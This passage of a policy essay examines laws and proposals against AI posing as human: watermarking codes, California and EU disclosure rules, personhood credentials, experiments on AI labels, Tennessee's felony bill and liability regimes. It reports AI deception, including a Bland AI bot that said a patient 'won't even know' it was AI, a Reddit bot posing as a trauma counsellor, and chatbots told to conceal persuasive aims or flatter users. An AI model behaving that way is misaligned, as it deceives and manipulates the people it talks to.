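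The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in June 2026. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply, and Anthropic counts around 190 signatories. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code treats no single marking technique as good enough, so signatories must use at least two where necessary, such as signed metadata and an invisible watermark.

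Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the watermark is compulsory only for texts longer than 200 tokens. The worked example suggests that a good detector could often work with fewer, but some minimum length is unavoidable. The 200-token threshold lets signatories leave unmarked most text messages and online comments, which are what a fake friend or a fake voter would usually write.

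The Code may still make Dennett's device plan more practical. Signatories must provide detectors, in principle free of charge, and by 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work together. They could do this by sharing a detector or by adding a readable "signpost" that tells software which detector to use. A phone maker could build on that, although the Code does not require it to. The Code is much milder than Dennett about the removal of marks. The press-standards body IPTC reports that signatories must keep existing metadata where they can, and that their terms and conditions must forbid users to strip it deliberately.

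California goes further with platforms and devices. Its AI Transparency Act of 2024, amended in 2025 by Assembly Bill 853, requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden information about origin into images, video and audio, but not text, and to offer a free detection tool. From January 2027, large social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines must look for this information in what they distribute, let users see it, and not knowingly remove it. Websites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that fails to add the required marks. This partly deals with openly released models, though only on sites that obey Californian law.

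From 2028, new cameras, phones and recorders for sale in California will have to let users embed information about the device and the time of recording, and will have to embed it by default. This is the nearest legal match to Dennett's plan for devices, but his plan was for phones to warn their owners about fakes, while California's phones will mark their own recordings as coming from a real device, much as a central bank marks real money. Removing the mark from a genuine photograph only makes it look less trustworthy.

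### Marking real people

In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a digital credential that would let people prove to a website that they are real people without revealing who they are.

She would get the credential from an issuer, perhaps a government office, which would check that she exists and has not already received one from it. Her phone would store a secret key. When a website asked for proof, the phone would send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The phone would also create a separate pseudonym for each website and reuse it whenever she returned. This would stop her from opening a thousand accounts on one website, but two websites could not compare records to learn that they had the same visitor, and the issuer could not track her either.

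This avoids the main weakness of watermarks, because an AI system gains nothing by leaving the credential out. It also works for three-word messages and for text from any model. But it proves only that a real person is behind the account. That person might let a chatbot write every post, or sell the use of the credential to someone else. With such a system on r/ChangeMyView, one of the Zurich researchers could still have posed as a trauma counsellor, since the credential wouldn't verify anyone's job. The researcher could not have posed as many different people without getting credentials from several issuers or borrowing them from colleagues. The scheme mainly limits how many fake people one operator can run, which Danaher considered the most dangerous thing about them.

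Parts of such a system already exist. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises and gives each person one digital ID. Regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered it to stop scanning in 2024, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data it had collected in Kenya. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Holders will be able to prove one fact about themselves, such as their age, without showing the rest of a document, and to use pseudonyms where no law requires a name. However, the regulation does not limit anyone to one account per website.

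How much privacy people lose depends on more than the mathematics. Even if nobody can trace what credential holders do online, the issuer knows who has enrolled and may hold scans of their eyes or copies of their passports. A website can ask for a user's name and telephone number along with the credential, which undoes the protection. A government that issues credentials might also refuse one to a dissident, or take it away.

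Adler and colleagues recognised many of these dangers and wanted several competing issuers, so that no single one could shut a person out. But each additional issuer would let the same person open another set of accounts. Adler and colleagues also wanted websites to leave room for people without a credential. If most websites required one anyway, people without papers, or with good reason to fear their government, would lose their place in public debate, and society would move towards the universal checking that Schliesser feared.

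## Laws on disclosure, liability and criminal penalties

Legislators have passed or proposed laws that resemble the rest of Dennett's demands, but there is no good evidence that his essay influenced any of them. California's first bot law predates the essay by almost five years. A committee of the state's Assembly quoted Harari in 2025 when it explained why people need to know whether they are talking to a machine.

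Others had proposed such rules before Dennett's 2023 essay. In 2015, the computer scientist Toby Walsh called for a "Turing red flag" law, named after the Victorian rule that someone had to walk in front of a motor vehicle with a red flag. Designers would have to make autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else and that identify themselves at the start of any interaction. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale wrote in *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) that AI should not "counterfeit humanity", the same metaphor Dennett later used.

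### Disclosure in California

California's Senate Bill 1001, in force since July 2019, applies only when someone uses a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity, with the aim of deceiving them about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 410*, 2025). Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable. The law therefore allows a bot to pose as a friend if it isn't used to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The Zurich researchers' fake trauma counsellor was probably legal under this law too, because it tried to change opinions rather than votes.

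The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have removed these limits. It defined a bot as an automated account or application that a reasonable person could believe is human and whose output comes almost entirely from software. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure it identified itself as a bot at first contact, answered truthfully when asked what it was, and did not try to mislead people about what it was. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation.

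The committee's analysis gave the example of a customer-service bot from Bland AI, which WIRED journalists tested in 2024 in a mock call from a dermatology office. The bot's instructions were to disclose that it was AI, but when the testers suggested that this might make the patient uncomfortable, it said that she "won't even know she's talking to an AI agent".

The Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025. According to LegiScan's *CA AB410*, a Senate committee held it that August, and no further action followed.

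California has since regulated particular kinds of chatbot instead. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) describes SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to give notice that the chatbot is AI wherever a reasonable person might think it is human. Operators must also give a reminder every three hours to users they know are minors. Another 2025 law forbids AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional.

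Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) summarises several more bills that the governor signed in 2026. Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot and let them ask for a human. Companion chatbots for children may not claim to be human. Advertisers must disclose prominent AI-generated performers. Another law removed the million-user threshold from the state's AI Transparency Act, so the act's marking requirements may now apply to many smaller systems.

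These laws cover many of the places where people meet chatbots, but they still don't cover an AI account that poses as an ordinary citizen in an online argument without trying to sell anything or win votes. Dennett was particularly worried about such accounts.

### The free-speech objection

Freedom of speech is one reason to keep such laws narrow. In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argued that a general disclosure duty could expose anonymous human speakers. If the state accuses an account of being an undisclosed bot, the person behind it may have to reveal their identity to prove that they wrote the posts. Lamo and Calo also worried that labels would make it easy for platforms and foreign governments to silence bots, including those that inform people or criticise the powerful.

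Two civil-liberties groups raised similar concerns about AB 410. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that requiring harmless bots to disclose that they are bots served no significant public interest and violated the First Amendment. Oakland Privacy defended anonymous whistleblowers, who might come to use bots, and mentioned a useful bot built by one of its members that posted an alert whenever a San Francisco Bay Area council put surveillance technology on its agenda. However, the member had never hidden that it was a bot.

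The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that a bot could still discuss anything as long as it identified itself, and that courts usually uphold disclosure rules because such rules restrict speech less than bans do. It also argued that the First Amendment protects people, and that what generative AI writes may be too weakly connected to the programmer to count as the programmer's speech. The committee cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had made a similar suggestion in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. But it conceded that some people might tune a bot so closely to their own message that the rule would affect their speech.

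This reply deals well with the label but not with the danger of exposing anonymous people. The bill's author agreed to limit it to bots that operate without human oversight, which would have protected someone who reads a chatbot's text and then posts it. But to enforce that limit, a prosecutor would have to find out whether anyone had read the text before it was posted, which might require identifying the account's owner.

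### The European and Chinese rules

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act is closer to the general rule that California did not adopt. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The rule applies whether or not the system is used to sell anything, and older systems got no extra time to comply. The rule has two exceptions. Providers need not disclose what is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and the police and other authorities may use undisclosed AI to investigate crimes where the law authorises it.

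European police are allowed to use counterfeit people. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give an AI undercover agent as an example. This may worry people who share Dennett's fear of governments, although the law that authorises such a system must specify its purpose and include safeguards.

The Commission interprets the "obvious" exception as covering only cases where "almost no doubt" remains. A coding assistant that only professional developers can use qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game, but a lifelike robotic pet or an ordinary help-desk chatbot does not. A notice hidden in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is a watermark that users cannot perceive. AI companions will probably need to repeat the disclosure, and every system must disclose what it is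 when someone asks.

The guidelines also answer a question Dennett left open, about AI agents that write on a user's behalf. If a person properly reviews a message and sends it herself, Article 50(1) does not require a disclosure. If the agent negotiates alone, it must disclose that it is AI and whom it represents, even if the user has the option to step in. A provider that cannot predict whether its agent will interact with people must build it to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may interpret the law differently.

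A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. But Article 50(1) applies only to providers. It does not cover a call centre that switches off a voice system's disclosure message, unless the call centre also counts as a provider, for example because it has modified the system and released it under its own name. Other laws, such as those against misleading consumers, may still apply. SB 1001 and AB 410 instead apply to whoever uses the bot, while Dennett wanted to punish both providers and users.

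China's rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), they cover services that imitate human personality and communication in continuous emotional interaction with users. According to Latham & Watkins, the risks the authorities had identified include emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users. An AI companion can cause all of these even if users know it is a machine, so the rules address a danger that a disclosure duty alone would not remove.

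### Whether a label changes anything

Experiments suggest that people who know they are dealing with AI are about as easy to persuade as people who don't. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an argument by GPT-4o for one of four policies that were not widely debated, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told each participant, at random, that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had, or nothing about the author.

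The text raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Labeling it as AI-written changed this effect by only 0.1 points compared with no label, and a difference larger than about two points in either direction is unlikely. Falsely labeling it as human-written raised support by about one point more than the AI label did, which could easily be chance. Nearly all participants believed the labels. Older people, however, responded about three points less favorably to the AI label than to the human one.

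Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested live conversation in the week before the EU duty began. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and varied what each group saw:

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent notice that it was AI | 13.1 points |
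| The same notice, plus its aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The last group read that the chatbot's operators had told it to change their opinion and to hide that goal. This halved the effect and made people favour stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. The plain AI notice may have failed because participants didn't need it, since 98–99% of every group, including the one without a label, realised they were talking to AI. The experiment is therefore a good test of a labelled chatbot but not of a disguised one.

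An experiment on personal advice had a similar result. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel. The chatbot was instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on their trust in it or on whether they thought they were right. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust slightly, but did not make them more willing to apologise or make amends.

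More specific warnings can work. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants changed their beliefs less when a chatbot's manipulative tactics were pointed out to them, and they rated its good intentions at 3.5 on average, compared with 5.0 in the control group. Labels on social media posts with AI-generated images also had a small but clear effect. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, they reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

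A picture is evidence that something happened, so learning that it is artificial removes a reason to believe it, but a good argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. The fake rape survivor's story on Reddit was more like the picture, because it counted as evidence only if the survivor existed. None of the text experiments tested invented life stories, and Gallegos and colleagues expected an AI label to matter more for personal, human-sounding appeals. These experiments therefore probably understate what disclosure would do against the deceptions that worried Dennett.

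The British participants also had to complete at least two rounds of conversation. Outside an experiment, someone who learns that a stranger is a bot can stop replying, and Harari thought arguing with a bot was a waste of time. A label could therefore help people even if it did not make the bot's arguments less persuasive.

However, people trust someone less if that person admits to using AI, according to 13 experiments with over 5,000 participants by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, described in the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Getting caught later damages trust even more, so hiding AI use makes sense only for those who expect to get away with it. This supports Dennett's view that voluntary honesty would not be enough and that the law would need penalties and a way to detect offenders.

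### Prison

In July 2023, two months after Dennett's essay, Harari told a United Nations conference in Geneva that people who fake human beings should go to prison for 20 years. Mollman (2023) reported in *Tech execs should face '20 years in jail' for letting A.I. bots* that he wanted the same penalty for those who allow fake people on their platforms without effective countermeasures. Like Dennett, he compared fake people with fake money. But he was clearer than Dennett about the scope of the crime, explaining that he wanted to ban passing bots off in public as real people, not making them. He said an AI doctor could be very helpful if patients knew it was not human.

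Tennessee's *Senate Bill 1493*, which Senator Becky Massey filed in December 2025, would have made it a crime to "knowingly train" AI to do any of eight things. Some were plainly dangerous, such as encouraging suicide, but the list also included giving emotional support, acting as a companion and simulating a human being, "including in appearance, voice, or other mannerisms". Each offense would have been a Class A felony, which carries a maximum sentence of 60 years in Tennessee. Victims could also have sued for either their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus punitive damages.

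This was very close to the strict reading of Dennett's ban, because labelling the system would not have exempted its developer. The bill's definition of a chatbot excluded customer-service bots and some voice assistants. But the offence applied to training "artificial intelligence", a broader term, so those exclusions might not have protected anyone.

The National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) objected that simulating human conversation is the whole purpose of products like ChatGPT and Claude. It added that developers rarely control what others do with their models, and that one state's law might force companies to withdraw products nationwide. The word "knowingly" in the bill would have given developers little protection, because every developer of a conversational model knows that it is training the model to converse like a person.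 The objection is convincing against the clause on simulating humans, but gives no reason to reject a crime limited to deliberate deception.

The felony never became law. On 23 April 2026, the Tennessee Senate replaced the bill's text with a plan for an advisory council, and the House then replaced that with a study. According to FastDemocracy, the governor signed the House version on 22 May. It requires TACIR, a state research commission, to report on AI by 31 January 2027. Some bill trackers are misleading about this. Legilist's *SB 1493*, for example, lists the bill as enacted and begins its summary with the felony, mentioning the amendments only further down. TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) confirms that the original bill "would have made it a felony".

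Tennessee did pass a narrower law that year. It forbids AI chatbots from presenting themselves to the public as able to act as qualified mental health professionals.

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, the bill would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes, and would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. Its criminal provisions cover chatbots that draw minors into sexual conduct or encourage suicide or violence, with a fine of up to $100,000 but no prison term. TACIR wrote in June 2026 that the federal government had not yet passed any significant law on AI.

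People who use fake identities to steal money can already go to prison, because fraud is a crime whatever tools they use. Dennett's proposal would also punish deception that involves no theft, as well as the companies that made the tools.

### Who pays for the harm

Dennett wanted AI companies to be strictly liable for any misuse of their products and of whatever those products went on to produce. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, is narrower. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm without proof of negligence, but a claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered a kind of damage the directive covers, and that the defect caused it.

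A widower who sends €40,000 to an online girlfriend that turns out to be an AI program run by a criminal cannot recover his savings under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial loss. If he becomes clinically depressed, he may have a claim, but he must first identify the company whose model the criminal used. He must then show that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect, which is hard if the criminal removed a disclosure that the company had built in. Under Dennett's rule, he would only have to prove the misuse and the loss.

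The directive makes some of this easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

The directive is less helpful when one AI system is derived from another. A business that substantially modifies someone else's AI outside the original maker's control becomes responsible for the modified product, and the original maker is normally not liable for the changes. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Dennett would have held the original maker liable for derived systems too. California addressed one part of this problem with a 2025 law, AB 316. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji explain that the law bars businesses that developed, modified or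 used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Claimants still have to prove the rest of their case.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers over defective products. Its definition of harm is broader than the EU's and includes financial loss, so a scam victim might recover lost savings. But the victim would have to prove that a defective design, an inadequate warning, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect caused the loss, and a criminal's misuse of the product would not be enough on its own.

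Even Dennett's stricter rule would leave out much of the harm he described. He expected insurers to push companies towards safer products, but insurers respond to claims, and nobody can sue over a small loss of trust in strangers online. Counterfeit money has the same problem, since a forged note costs the person left holding it a known sum but costs everyone else far too little to sue over. The state can prosecute a forger without finding those people, and under the AI Act it can fine a company for hiding that its chatbots are AI without finding anyone they have harmed.
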